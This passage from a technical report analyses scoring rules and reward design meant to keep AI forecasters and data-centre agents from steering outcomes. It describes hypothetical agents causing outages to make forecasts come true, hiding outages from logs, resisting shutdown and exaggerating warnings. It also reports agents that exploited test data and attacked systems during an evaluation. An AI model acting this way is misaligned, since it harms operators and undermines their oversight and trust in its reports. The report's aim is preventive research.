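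The rule also covers how developers choose between saved versions of a model. They may compare the versions on the fixed data, but they may not keep whichever made the best forecasts after release. They may add next week's outage to the data for a later training run as an ordinary observation, but they may not use it to reward the forecast that came before it.

The training data also need special treatment, because a model that imitates human writing may pick up human goals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor would have to judge separately whether the product is safe.

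*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. If two futures were equally likely given everything known at the time of training, swapping their labels, and relabelling the predictor's answers to match, should make no difference to how training treats the predictor. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at each turn, and the published forecast sets the odds within certain limits, so many different forecasts would be correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +10 by always forecasting that a move in that direction was more likely. An invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other side.

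But an invariant predictor could still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and says the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which it doesn't analyse. It also concedes that outsiders would struggle to test for invariance by watching what a model does. A developer can more easily check the informal rule, by looking for any way live results could affect the reward or the choice of model.

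An honest forecast can still do harm when someone reads it, so the design adds a guardrail. Before releasing a forecast, separate software queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. Suppose the probabilities are 3% with the release and 1% without it. Releasing the forecast would roughly triple the odds of harm, raising their natural logarithm by about 1.1. If the operator has limited that increase to 1, the software withholds the forecast. The guardrail takes consequences into account, but people write its criteria openly and the predictor is not rewarded for satisfying them.

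The paper then puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

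The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the reasons why R and C should be small. R should be small because these harms would require many errors that fit together. For instance, a predictor that helped a chatbot damage the mental health of 100 people might have to approve harmful messages thousands of times. C should be small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. This reasoning works better for a long plot than for an outage, because a single forecast that is far too low could lead engineers to postpone a repair. The paper excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction is likely to cause.

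It also leaves out unintended errors from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, interactions between predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It assumes that the data contain enough information for the predictor to recognise the danger, and that nobody has selected the data to push it towards a harmful result. These exclusions matter a great deal in a data centre, where the operator wants a system that acts on the forecasts. Lu and Bengio describe a setup where a separate agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates whether it would fix the fault or interrupt a service, and preset limits decide whether the patch goes ahead. The predictor then has no stake in the outcome, but the agent proposing the patch still needs a goal.

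### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Even a disinterested forecast can change the outcome once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding only the forecasts that nobody sees. They consider an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and then people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores it automatically. The reward is

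reward = I × S

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Since only hidden answers earn anything, the oracle does best by always giving the correct forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. Persuading a reader gains it nothing.

They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the forecast stayed hidden. If the forecast was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, a public forecast of 6 therefore led to an actual profit of 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong because it had learned to predict what each company would make if the forecast stayed hidden.

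*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes that mismatch its main objection. Anyone who asks the question and reads the answer already knows that the assumption is false. This is a loss for an investor, who wants to know about the 7.8, but an engineer deciding whether to move jobs off a cluster needs to know the risk of an outage if nobody acts on the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about warnings, which people hope will prove false because somebody acted on them.

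Hiding answers also slows the forecaster's learning and leaves engineers without some forecasts. If an operator asked one question a day and hid 5% of the answers, the forecaster would learn from about 18 forecasts a year, and the engineers would have to work without a forecast on those days. They couldn't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

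*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real answers by having the system plan in an imagined world where no one reads them. Bengio and colleagues would instead put the assumption in the question, asking for the probability given that someone deletes the answer at once. They warn that if the assumption contradicts the training data outright, the probability is undefined and the system could give any answer without penalty.

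None of these versions is enough for an agent that can act. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the method with a causal diagram. The world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. But a restart brings the cluster down whether or not anyone reads the forecast, and the agent is still rewarded for accuracy when its forecast is hidden. The agent could also raise its score by tampering with the record used for automatic scoring. The method therefore suits a read-only adviser such as Prism, but not the agent that runs the data centre.

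Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecaster that can return only a whole-number percentage can't add a paragraph designed to sway the engineers, although the number alone may sway them.

### Whether trained systems find these rewards

Experiments showing that AI systems learn to change what they are scored on would strengthen the case for all these precautions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one task the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. A learner could therefore accept a worse score now to get a better one later.

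Ordinary training almost never produced that behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave the bad forecast that made later forecasts easier. Selecting learners by their results was enough to favour those that had changed their own task, even though the scoring formula stayed the same.

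In a second task, the researchers trained learners to maximise only their immediate reward, but some learned to sacrifice it for a later one. This happened in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method, without any selection between learners. So a developer can't assume that later rewards won't influence a model just because its objective leaves them out.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its task easier, the next would get the benefit. That removed most of the bad behaviour in the simple tasks. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where selected learners predicted clicks more accurately but changed the readers' interests faster. An operator could rotate outage forecasters between clusters, but an agent would still be rewarded for a restart that improved its score within the week, before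 it moved on.

These learners were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately made it possible to gain by changing the task. The experiments show how selection can bring out such behaviour, but they don't measure how often it would happen in a modern agent. Newer evidence mostly concerns agents that exploit the test. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), commercial AI agents looked for signals in simulated market data, and in 41 runs one of them submitted forecasting models that exploited duplicated data in the test's design. Lu and Bengio recount how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The second case is more worrying because the agents acted on real systems outside the test. But neither case involved an agent making its own forecast come true.

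*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a more direct test, though only as future work. A researcher would tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. The researcher would then repeat the question after telling the model that people will ignore its answer. A model that favours self-fulfilling answers might pick simple experiments with predictable results in the first case.

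No published experiment seems to have tested whether a forecasting agent with the tools to cause the events it is scored on learns to do so. An operator could run such an experiment on a test cluster by training one copy of an agent on live outages and another on replayed logs, then comparing how often each restarts machines after a high forecast. Until someone does, we can infer the danger only from how the reward is calculated and from evidence on related problems.

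### Disinterest or a benign interest

The insurable-interest rule and consequence-invariant training differ on the outage. Under the insurance rule, if an agent must have a stake, it should lose something when the cluster fails, or at least gain nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* would rule out training the predictor even to prefer that the harm doesn't happen, because a reward for good outcomes also gives a system a reason to choose answers for their effects.

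A benign stake can let a forecaster score higher by lying. Suppose the true risk of an outage is 0.2, and the engineers will carry out extra maintenance only if the forecast is at least 0.5. The maintenance would cut the risk to 0.05. The last column shows what happens if the operator also deducts one point for an outage.

| Report | Chance of an outage | Expected Brier score | Expected reward with the penalty |
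|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The agent does better by reporting 0.2 under the Brier score alone, but the penalty gives it a reason to report 0.5 and frighten the engineers into acting. The cluster is safer that week, but the operator pays for maintenance it might not have chosen, and the engineers may later learn to ignore the forecasts. An agent with this penalty could also gain by keeping an outage out of the log or resisting a planned shutdown.

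Krueger and colleagues draw a related distinction between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They think the first is often better. People change their minds for good reasons, and a system with a stake in preventing that might interfere.

A model can become out of date if its developer keeps it disinterested by never scoring its live forecasts. Scientist AI would address this by adding recent outcomes to the data for each new training run. A company that retrained it every night would come close to *FutureWorld*'s daily cycle, but the model would still treat each outcome as one more fact to explain, whereas *FutureWorld* reinforces the attempts that scored well, including any actions in them.

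Selection is harder to keep out because developers can control how they choose between their own models but can't stop customers from comparing results. A developer may follow the rule perfectly and still sell its forecaster in competition with ten others. If customers keep the forecasters with the best live records, they are selecting roughly as population-based training did in the 2020 experiments, and a forecaster that quietly makes its own forecasts come true will look like the best.

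A disinterested predictor also has no reason to prevent an outage. That doesn't matter if it only gives forecasts and somebody else looks after the cluster. Disinterest is the better aim for such a forecaster, because a benign stake would give it a reason to shade the truth but no useful power to help. But if the agent runs the data centre, its operator probably already rewards it for uptime, speed or low power use, and each of those rewards may depend on whether an outage happens. Leaving the forecasting score out of its reward would not make it disinterested, because its other rewards would still give it a net stake in the outage.

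## Setting the direction and size of a stake

An operator may reward the agent that runs its data centre both for uptime and for accurate outage forecasts. The forecasting reward can outweigh the uptime reward, so that the agent does better if the cluster goes down. The operator can correct the direction of this stake by adding one more term to the agent's reward.

Shi and colleagues call a way of paying forecasters principal-aligned if it never rewards them for making the outcome worse for the principal. Their paper characterises every proper scoring rule with that property. The calculations below on payment size, hedging and training are original to this report and use the paper's formulas but not its proofs.

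### Paying for a week without an outage

Suppose the operator pays the agent its Brier score, plus a fixed amount k if the week passes without an outage:

reward = 1 − (y − r)² + k(1 − y)

Here r and y are again the report and the outcome. The last term is the non-occurrence payment, which the agent gets in any week without an outage, whatever it forecast. If the agent reports 0.8 and k is 1, it gets 0.96 if the outage happens and 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 if it doesn't. With the payment, an outage lowers the agent's reward by 0.40, instead of raising it by 0.60 as it would under the Brier score alone.

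The payment doesn't give the agent a reason to shade its forecast. If the true probability of an outage is q, the agent can expect

expected reward = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)² + k(1 − q)

The report r still appears only in the squared term, so the best report is still q. More generally, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states that a proper score stays proper after adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. The argument assumes that the forecast doesn't change the chance of an outage. If engineers act on the forecast, the payment can reward exaggerated warnings.

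A penalty of k for an outage would create the same incentives, since it differs from the payment only by a constant. The payment is better suited to outside forecasters, who might refuse a contract that could leave them owing money.

### How large the payment has to be

To find the right size, compare an agent that leaves the risk at its starting value p with one that raises it to some higher value q. Both then report honestly. Subtracting one expected reward from the other gives

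gain from raising the risk = (q − p)(q + p − 1 − k)

The first bracket is positive, so the agent gains from raising the risk only if q + p is more than 1 + k. At most, it can make the outage certain (q = 1), and it then gains only if p is more than k. A payment at least as large as the starting probability therefore removes any gain from raising it. The table shows the expected rewards when p is 0.2.

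| What the agent does | Chance of an outage | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cluster alone | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Carries out extra maintenance | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.90 |
| Rules out an outage entirely | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Causes an outage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Causing an outage only ties with leaving the cluster alone when k is 0.2, and it is the worst choice in the table when k is 1.

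To set k equal to p, the operator would need to know p, but it asked for a forecast because it didn't. Suppose it guesses 0.2 and sets k to that, but the agent has noticed a failing fan and correctly puts the risk at 0.8. After an honest report, the agent has a stake of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in the outage. The payment is too small in the weeks when the agent knows about a danger that the operator has missed. Setting k at 1 removes the need to guess, because no probability can be higher than 1.

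Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reach a similar condition by considering an expert who recommends an action to a company and also predicts how it will turn out. If the company pays the expert only for accuracy, he earns the most by recommending an action with a predictable result, even a bad one. They prove that the payment rules that avoid this problem all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, and never letting him bet against it.

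The non-occurrence payment fits that description. An agent that reports r in effect holds 1 + k − 2r shares in the cluster's uptime, each of which pays one point if there is no outage. When k is 1, the agent holds two shares if it reports 0 and none if it reports 1. With any smaller k, an agent that reports a high enough r holds a negative number of shares, which is a bet on the outage.

When the stake k is 1, an agent that reports a probability of 1 gains nothing by causing or preventing the outage. If k were raised to 1.5, the agent would lose at least half a point by causing it. The operator also has to allow for the agent's other rewards. If a bonus for saving electricity pays 0.3 whenever the cluster is down, k has to be at least 1.3.

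### Changes that spoil the formula

If an operator doubled the Brier score in weeks without an outage instead of adding a separate payment, perhaps for simplicity, the agent would misreport. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that multiplying a proper score by a factor that depends on the outcome makes it improper. With the doubled score, an agent that believed the risk of an outage was one half would do best to report one third.

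The timing of rewards can cause the same fault. An outage on Tuesday settles the question that day, but if there is no outage, the question stays open until Sunday. An agent that prefers earlier rewards would therefore have an extra reason to favor an outage. The operator can prevent this by giving all rewards on Sunday.

The operator also has to fix k before it sees the forecast. Although k needs to be only as large as p, setting it equal to the probability the agent reports would let the agent raise its reward by reporting a higher number. An agent that believed the risk was 0.2 would do best to report 0.6. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a related conflict, in which an agent's report earns a score and also decides whether somebody approves a request. Unless the approval rule is a straight-line function of the report, it gives the agent a reason to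 misreport.

The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a score which is proper for such an agent may not be proper for one that dislikes risk, and the non-occurrence payment can make this worse. An agent that values rewards by their logarithm, for example, cares less about each extra point than about the last. If it believes the risk is 0.2, it would report about 0.30 under the Brier score alone and about 0.41 with k at 1. The higher report lowers its reward in a quiet week, when it is already doing well, and raises it in a bad one. A known correction adjusts the payments to cancel the effect of the agent's attitude to risk, but the operator has to know that attitude. Standard training methods maximise average reward, although a trained model may not behave as if it does.

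When a question has more than two answers, no fixed value of k is always large enough. Suppose the operator asks which of two identical clusters will fail this week, and each has a 10% risk, with no chance that both fail. By shifting work between them, the agent could give one a risk of 20.1% and the other no risk at all. The total risk would rise slightly, but the week would be easier to predict, and the agent's average score under the three-answer version of the Brier score would improve by about 0.019. To outweigh that, k would have to be about 19. If the shift raised the total risk by less, k would have to be larger still. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that a rule that never rewards a worse choice can reward honest estimates of how well things will go for the principal, but not of details that make no difference to the principal. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no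 question about an outage, because its probability is all the operator needs to work out the expected loss.

### Logarithmic scores

Many forecasting tests use a logarithmic score, which pays ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It is also proper, but it gives the agent a stake of

stake = ln r − ln(1 − r)

in the event. The stake is about 1.4 after a report of 0.8, about 4.6 after a report of 0.99, and about 6.9 after a report of 0.999. It grows without limit as the report approaches 1, so no single k works for every forecast. An operator could refuse reports above 0.99 and set k at about 4.6, but then an agent that was certain of an outage could not say so.

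The difference follows from Gneiting and Raftery's results. Under any proper score, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of the true probability, meaning that its graph bends upwards. Its slope is therefore greatest where the event is nearly certain, and k has to match the slope there, which is 1 for the Brier score and infinite for the logarithmic score.

Trading profit has no natural upper limit either. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on live questions, uses the Brier score partly because agents can't raise it through the size or timing of a bet, as they can with trading profit. The benchmark is meant to measure skill rather than appetite for risk. The Brier score also limits an agent's stake in each outcome to one point, which a non-occurrence payment of one point would cover.

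### The cost with many forecasters

Shi and colleagues also prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism will, in the worst case, cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that isn't.

A prediction market shows how the gap can arise. In a market that uses a quadratic scoring rule, each trader gets the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast before it. The payments therefore add up to the last forecast's score minus the first's. If the price starts at one half, the organiser never pays more than 0.25 points in total, however many agents trade. Non-occurrence payments don't cancel in this way. If ten agents can each restart the cluster, each needs a payment that it would lose by doing so, and with k at 1 the organiser pays ten points for a week when the event doesn't occur. The theorem covers every principal-aligned mechanism, not just the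 one in this example.

Comparing the costs of mechanisms makes sense only if they reward effort equally, since paying nothing is cheap and safe but doesn't reward effort at all. Shi and colleagues measure the reward for effort by how much a forecaster could lose by giving the same answer every time without doing any work. *Erratum to: Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009) corrects their definition so that a scoring rule provides an incentive of c if, for every constant answer, there are some true probabilities for which an honest report pays at least c more. Under the Brier score, the safest constant answer is 0.5, which loses the forecaster 0.25 when the event is certain or impossible, so c is 0.25. Adding k leaves c unchanged because an agent that does no work receives the payment too.

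Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar drawback in their setting, where rules that strictly reward honesty also give a positive expected reward to experts whose information turns out to be worthless.

How much this matters depends on whether the payment is in points or money. A developer that trains ten copies of a model uses points, which cost nothing. A company that hires ten outside forecasting services has to pay money. It could spend less by offering the payment only to services that can affect the cluster and scoring the rest in the ordinary way.

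### How many contracts a trading agent may hold

A trading agent can buy "yes" contracts on an outage to protect its principal, much as a merchant insures a ship. Suppose the outage would cost the principal $1 million, and the agent could raise its probability by 0.1. It has already paid for its contracts, so their price no longer matters. The change in the principal's expected position is

net gain = 0.1 × (C − L)

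where C is the amount the contracts would pay and L is the principal's loss.

| "Yes" contracts held | Gain on the contracts | Extra expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| $1.5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Capping C at L removes the gain, so the holding is a hedge and no longer partly a wager. The 1774 Act similarly capped what a policyholder could recover.

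But the limit protects the principal only if the agent's reward covers the combined position, including both columns. Many companies would judge a trading agent by the profit on its trading book. An agent rewarded that way gains $80,000 by raising the risk, even when it holds only the $0.8 million hedge, because the loss comes out of another budget. It therefore still has a reason to cause the outage, even though every contract is within the limit.

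The agent's share of the principal's losses should be at least as large as its share of its own trading profit. If its reward rises by 10% of its trading profit but falls by only 1% of the principal's losses, raising the risk on the smaller holding gains it $8,000 and costs it $1,000, which leaves it $7,000 better off.

The limit also has to change with the potential loss. If engineers act on a warning and move half the jobs to another cluster, an outage might cost only $0.5 million. The $0.8 million of contracts would then exceed the loss, and raising the probability of an outage by 0.1 would increase the expected value of the combined position by $30,000. The agent should have to sell contracts as soon as the loss they cover shrinks.

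### Traders who push in opposite directions

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) uses a mathematical model to test whether traders' efforts to influence an outcome cancel out when some hold "yes" contracts and others hold "no" contracts. In the model, a company's employees trade on whether a project will finish on time, and they can help it along or hold it back. They start with different opinions and dislike risk, and each further increase in their influence takes more effort than the last.

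Traders push towards the outcome they have bet on, so optimists buy "yes" contracts and work to make the event happen, while pessimists bet against it and work to prevent it. Some of this effort is wasted because each side undoes part of the other's work, but the two sides don't usually cancel exactly. If two traders dislike risk equally, the price settles between their beliefs, and each pushes harder the further its own belief is from the price. For example, if one ends up putting the probability at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the price is about 0.18. The first trader's belief is about 0.12 from the price and the second's is about 0.08, so the first, who bet on the event, has about one and a half times as much reason to push.

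In this two-trader case, the traders' overall push is always towards the event when the price is below one half. That might be welcome if the event is the completion of a project. It is a problem in a market on outages, because an outage in any one week is usually unlikely, so the traders who want one would push harder than those who don't. The model assumes that no trader thinks its own purchases move the price, which is doubtful in a small company market. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure the effect in practice.

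Traders may also cooperate, as Alice and Bob do when they share the profit in the 2014 model by Chakraborty and Das. Alice doesn't know whether Bob will trade, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) calculates how likely it must be that Bob won't trade for Alice's price to be a real forecast. In one case with a quadratic score, where Alice is 75% sure that Bob privately leans towards "yes", she sets a collusive price unless that probability is at least about 95%.

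The choice of scoring rule affects how Alice and Bob divide the profit, but it doesn't stop them from colluding. Alice takes 75% under the quadratic score and about 68% under the logarithmic one. If many other people who don't trade also help decide the outcome, however, Bob's choices can depend on what he privately knows, so the market recovers some information.

Neither outcome is bad for anyone in that game, so Alice and Bob coordinate on the one that suits them. Suppose instead that a principal preferred "no" and paid each of them one point multiplied by the share of votes for "no". If both traded, both would vote "no" every time, whatever they privately believed. A data-centre operator wants this, since a "no" vote corresponds to keeping the cluster up. But if the votes were ratings of a teacher, the payment would make them useless, because they would no longer reflect what Alice and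 Bob thought of the teacher.

The effort an action takes can also matter. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, allow for the extra effort a trader may have to make to work hard on a project instead of loafing. They find that trading can remain honest if this extra effort stays within a certain range. To rely on this, an operator would have to know how much effort each action takes its agent, and a restart may take almost none.

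### What an agent may do for the sake of safety

A stake in uptime gives the agent a reason to prevent outages, but also to keep them out of the log. If an agent rewarded only by the Brier score reports a 0.2 chance of an outage, it gains 0.60 when an outage goes unrecorded. With k at 1, it gains 1.60. The operator bases the reward on the record, and agents can find it easier to change a record than the thing it measures. In the five-minute Bitcoin contract that Dai and colleagues studied, a small stake was enough to distort prices in a much larger market. About 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands in a typical window, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

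The operator can keep the agent from controlling the log by using a monitor that the agent can't reach. It should also avoid setting k much higher than necessary. Setting k at 10 instead of 1.5 would add hardly any protection against deliberate outages, and would make a hidden outage worth about ten points.

The agent may also do too much to prevent outages. With a large enough stake, it might turn away jobs to keep the cluster idle, or put off a software update that carries a small risk. Deducting the cost of prevention from its reward helps, but the deduction has to be on the right scale. Suppose an outage costs the operator $1 million, and the operator deducts one point of reward for every $1 million spent on prevention. Maintenance that cuts the risk from 0.2 to 0.05 saves the operator $150,000 on average. But it raises the agent's expected reward from 1.64 to about 1.90 before the deduction,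 so the agent would be willing to spend up to $262,500 on it. The extra $112,500 comes from the Brier score, which rises because a safer week is easier to predict.

The operator should make the forecasting score small compared with the payment. Boeken and colleagues suggest something similar for forecasts that determine what the principal does. They would first pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the principal, then add a proper score too small to make a worse action attractive. If the operator cut the Brier score to a tenth of its size and kept k at 1, the agent would spend at most about $161,000 on the maintenance. The agent would still do best by forecasting honestly, but the reward for effort, Shi and colleagues' c, would fall from 0.25 to 0.025, and the agent might then not read the error logs carefully. The operator has to choose between a sharper forecast and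 better behavior, and behavior seems more important for an agent that can take the cluster down.

Barring traders in a market from holding "yes" contracts on bad events would be a simpler way to give them a stake in safety, but it would also hide bad news. Suppose "yes" contracts cost 20 cents and an agent that has seen the failing fan thinks the risk is 60%. It can't buy "yes", so it can only refrain from buying "no", and the price stays at 20 cents. The non-occurrence payment doesn't have this drawback, because an agent with k at 1 can report any probability.

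A market could copy that feature by giving each agent 1,000 "no" contracts at the start and letting it sell them, but never more than it holds. The agent that had seen the fan would sell, and the price of an outage would rise. It would never hold a bet on the outage, but once it had sold all its contracts, it couldn't pass on any more bad news. This is close to Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme of giving an expert shares that he can sell but not sell short. Giving out the contracts would cost up to $1,000 per trader, so the overpayment problem returns.

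### When people disagree about what is bad

All these payments require someone to decide which outcome is worse. This is usually easy for an outage. But if staff shut the cluster down because of a fire, an agent with k at 1 could lose up to two points and would have a reason to resist. The operator can prevent this by not counting shutdowns that staff order. No similar remedy exists for an interest rate cut, because paying the agent if the cut doesn't happen would align it with savers, and reversing the payment would align it with borrowers. Shi and colleagues extend their results to a principal whose preferences are uncertain and find a similar overpayment there.

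*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the choice by having several forecasters compete, with each one's gain equal to the others' loss, so nobody has to label an outcome as bad. If one forecaster makes the world more predictable, its rivals benefit just as much, so it gains nothing. According to a LessWrong discussion, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, this fails when the forecasters can act as well as predict, since each can raise its own score and lower its rivals' by making its own forecast come true. With two agents that report 0.8 and 0.2, the first scores 0.60 more than the second if the outage happens and 0.60 less if it doesn't. Its stake is 1.20, twice what it would be under the Brier score alone, so competition makes the incentive worse for agents with access to the cluster.

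### Training that cancels the payment

Competition also cancels the non-occurrence payment, since either all forecasters of the same outage get k or none do. A developer can create this competition unintentionally by training with GRPO, as *FutureWorld* does, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's average. If every attempt shares one outcome, the payment raises every score and the average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect what the model learns.

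In the earlier example, three attempts report 0.2 and leave the cluster alone, while a fourth reports 1 and restarts it. When k is 1, the result depends on whether the four attempts share a cluster.

| Set-up | Reward for leaving the cluster alone | Reward for causing the outage | Group average | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cluster | 0.36 | 1 | 0.52 | Causing the outage |
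| A separate cluster for each attempt | 1.64 on average | 1 | 1.48 | Leaving the cluster alone |

On the shared cluster, all four attempts lose the payment because of the outage, including the three that did nothing wrong. The fourth beats the average by 0.48, the same margin as if k were zero. With separate clusters, only the fourth loses the payment, and it falls 0.48 below the average.

Separate clusters are practical for tests and simulations but not for a live data centre, where the developer could instead compare each reward with a fixed baseline, such as the agent's average over earlier weeks. In the week of the restart, this would discourage all four attempts, and the one responsible least, because it still scored highest. Over many weeks, though, training would favour leaving the cluster alone. Attempts that did so would average close to 1.64 as long as other attempts rarely caused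 outages, while attempts that caused an outage would never get more than 1. If the agent caused outages often, even attempts that left the cluster alone would lose the payment most weeks, and training would discourage outages much less. The developer should therefore train the agent on separate clusters before giving it access to a shared one.

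## Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome by being published

The non-occurrence payment preserves the incentive to forecast honestly only if the forecast doesn't affect the chance of an outage. Even a read-only system such as Prism can affect that chance, because engineers who read its warning may take precautions.

Suppose an adviser of this kind reports a probability r, and the engineers take more precautions the higher it is. The true risk of an outage that week is then

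risk = 0.3 − 0.25r

A report of 0 leaves the risk at 0.3 and a report of 1 lowers it to 0.05, so the report is a performative prediction. A report of 0.3 would be correct if nobody read it, but the engineers' reaction lowers the risk to 0.225. Only a report of 0.24 is still correct after they react, since 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.24. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it will still be right after people act on it. The paper uses this standard because readers can rely on such a forecast.

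### Several correct forecasts, or none

If the risk never jumps as the report changes, at least one fixed point exists. There is exactly one if the risk always changes by less than the report does, as in the outage example. Otherwise there can be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each produce a run with exactly that probability.

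In other cases no forecast is correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low, because the patient gets no extra care, and any forecast above 70% is too high, because the extra care lowers the chance to 20%. If a model were retrained on the results, its forecasts would swing back and forth across the threshold.

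### Why proper scores miss the fixed point

The adviser in the outage example has an expected Brier score of 0.7 + 0.85r − 1.5r², where r is the risk it reports. The score is highest when the adviser reports about 0.283 instead of 0.24. The true risk is then about 0.229, so the adviser overstates it by about five percentage points.

After a report of 0.24, the adviser scores 0.52 more in a quiet week than in a week with an outage. It therefore gains by frightening the engineers a little. A slight exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy, because the penalty is the square of a small number. The adviser's best report satisfies

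report − true risk = ½ × slope × stake

where the slope is the change in risk per unit of change in the report, here −0.25, and the stake is 2r − 1. At 0.283 the stake is about −0.43, which gives the error of 0.054. The error disappears only if the report has no influence or the agent has no stake.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score, there is a case with a single fixed point where some other report scores higher. They also show that when the reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

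In the bank run example, the Brier score rewards the newspaper's AI more for reporting that a run is certain than for reporting any of the fixed points. The report makes the chance of a run about 95%, so the AI's expected score is about 0.95. The 60% fixed point scores 0.76, and the 10% and 90% ones, where the outcome is easier to predict, score 0.91 each. The best reassuring forecast scores about 0.92.

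### Choosing a different scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the report affects the risk. The error depends on the size of the stake compared with how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, which keep that ratio small for every report. One such rule for the outage example is

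score = e^(−25r) × (1 − 25(y − r))

where y is again the outcome. The adviser's best report is then 0.248 against a true risk of 0.238. The score is also always lower after an outage, so this version never gives the adviser a stake in one.

The rule's drawback is that it penalizes an error of a given size about 500 times as heavily when the true risk is 0.05 as when it is 0.3. A model trained on this score might learn to forecast much less carefully in dangerous weeks than in safe ones. Any rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

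With three or more outcomes, such as no outage, a partial outage and a complete outage, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is roughly proportional to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that maximised the Brier score. On yes-or-no questions where each extra percentage point in the forecast raised the true probability by 0.2 points, the highest-scoring report could be wrong by up to 10 points. They also ran 1,000 simulations with five possible outcomes and random reactions to the forecast, of which 948 finished. On average, the highest-scoring report was 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 away from the fixed point. A distance of 0.100 is equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability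 from one outcome to another. Because the reactions were random, an operator can't use these averages to predict the error when its own engineers react to a forecast.

### Learning from past outcomes

A forecaster can also reach a fixed point through training that never rewards it for steering. Suppose the operator trains the adviser to match the outage rate that followed its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as given. If it starts by reporting 0.3, outages occur in 22.5% of weeks. It then reports 0.225, and the rate rises to about 24.4%. When it reports 0.244, the rate falls to about 23.9%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.24.

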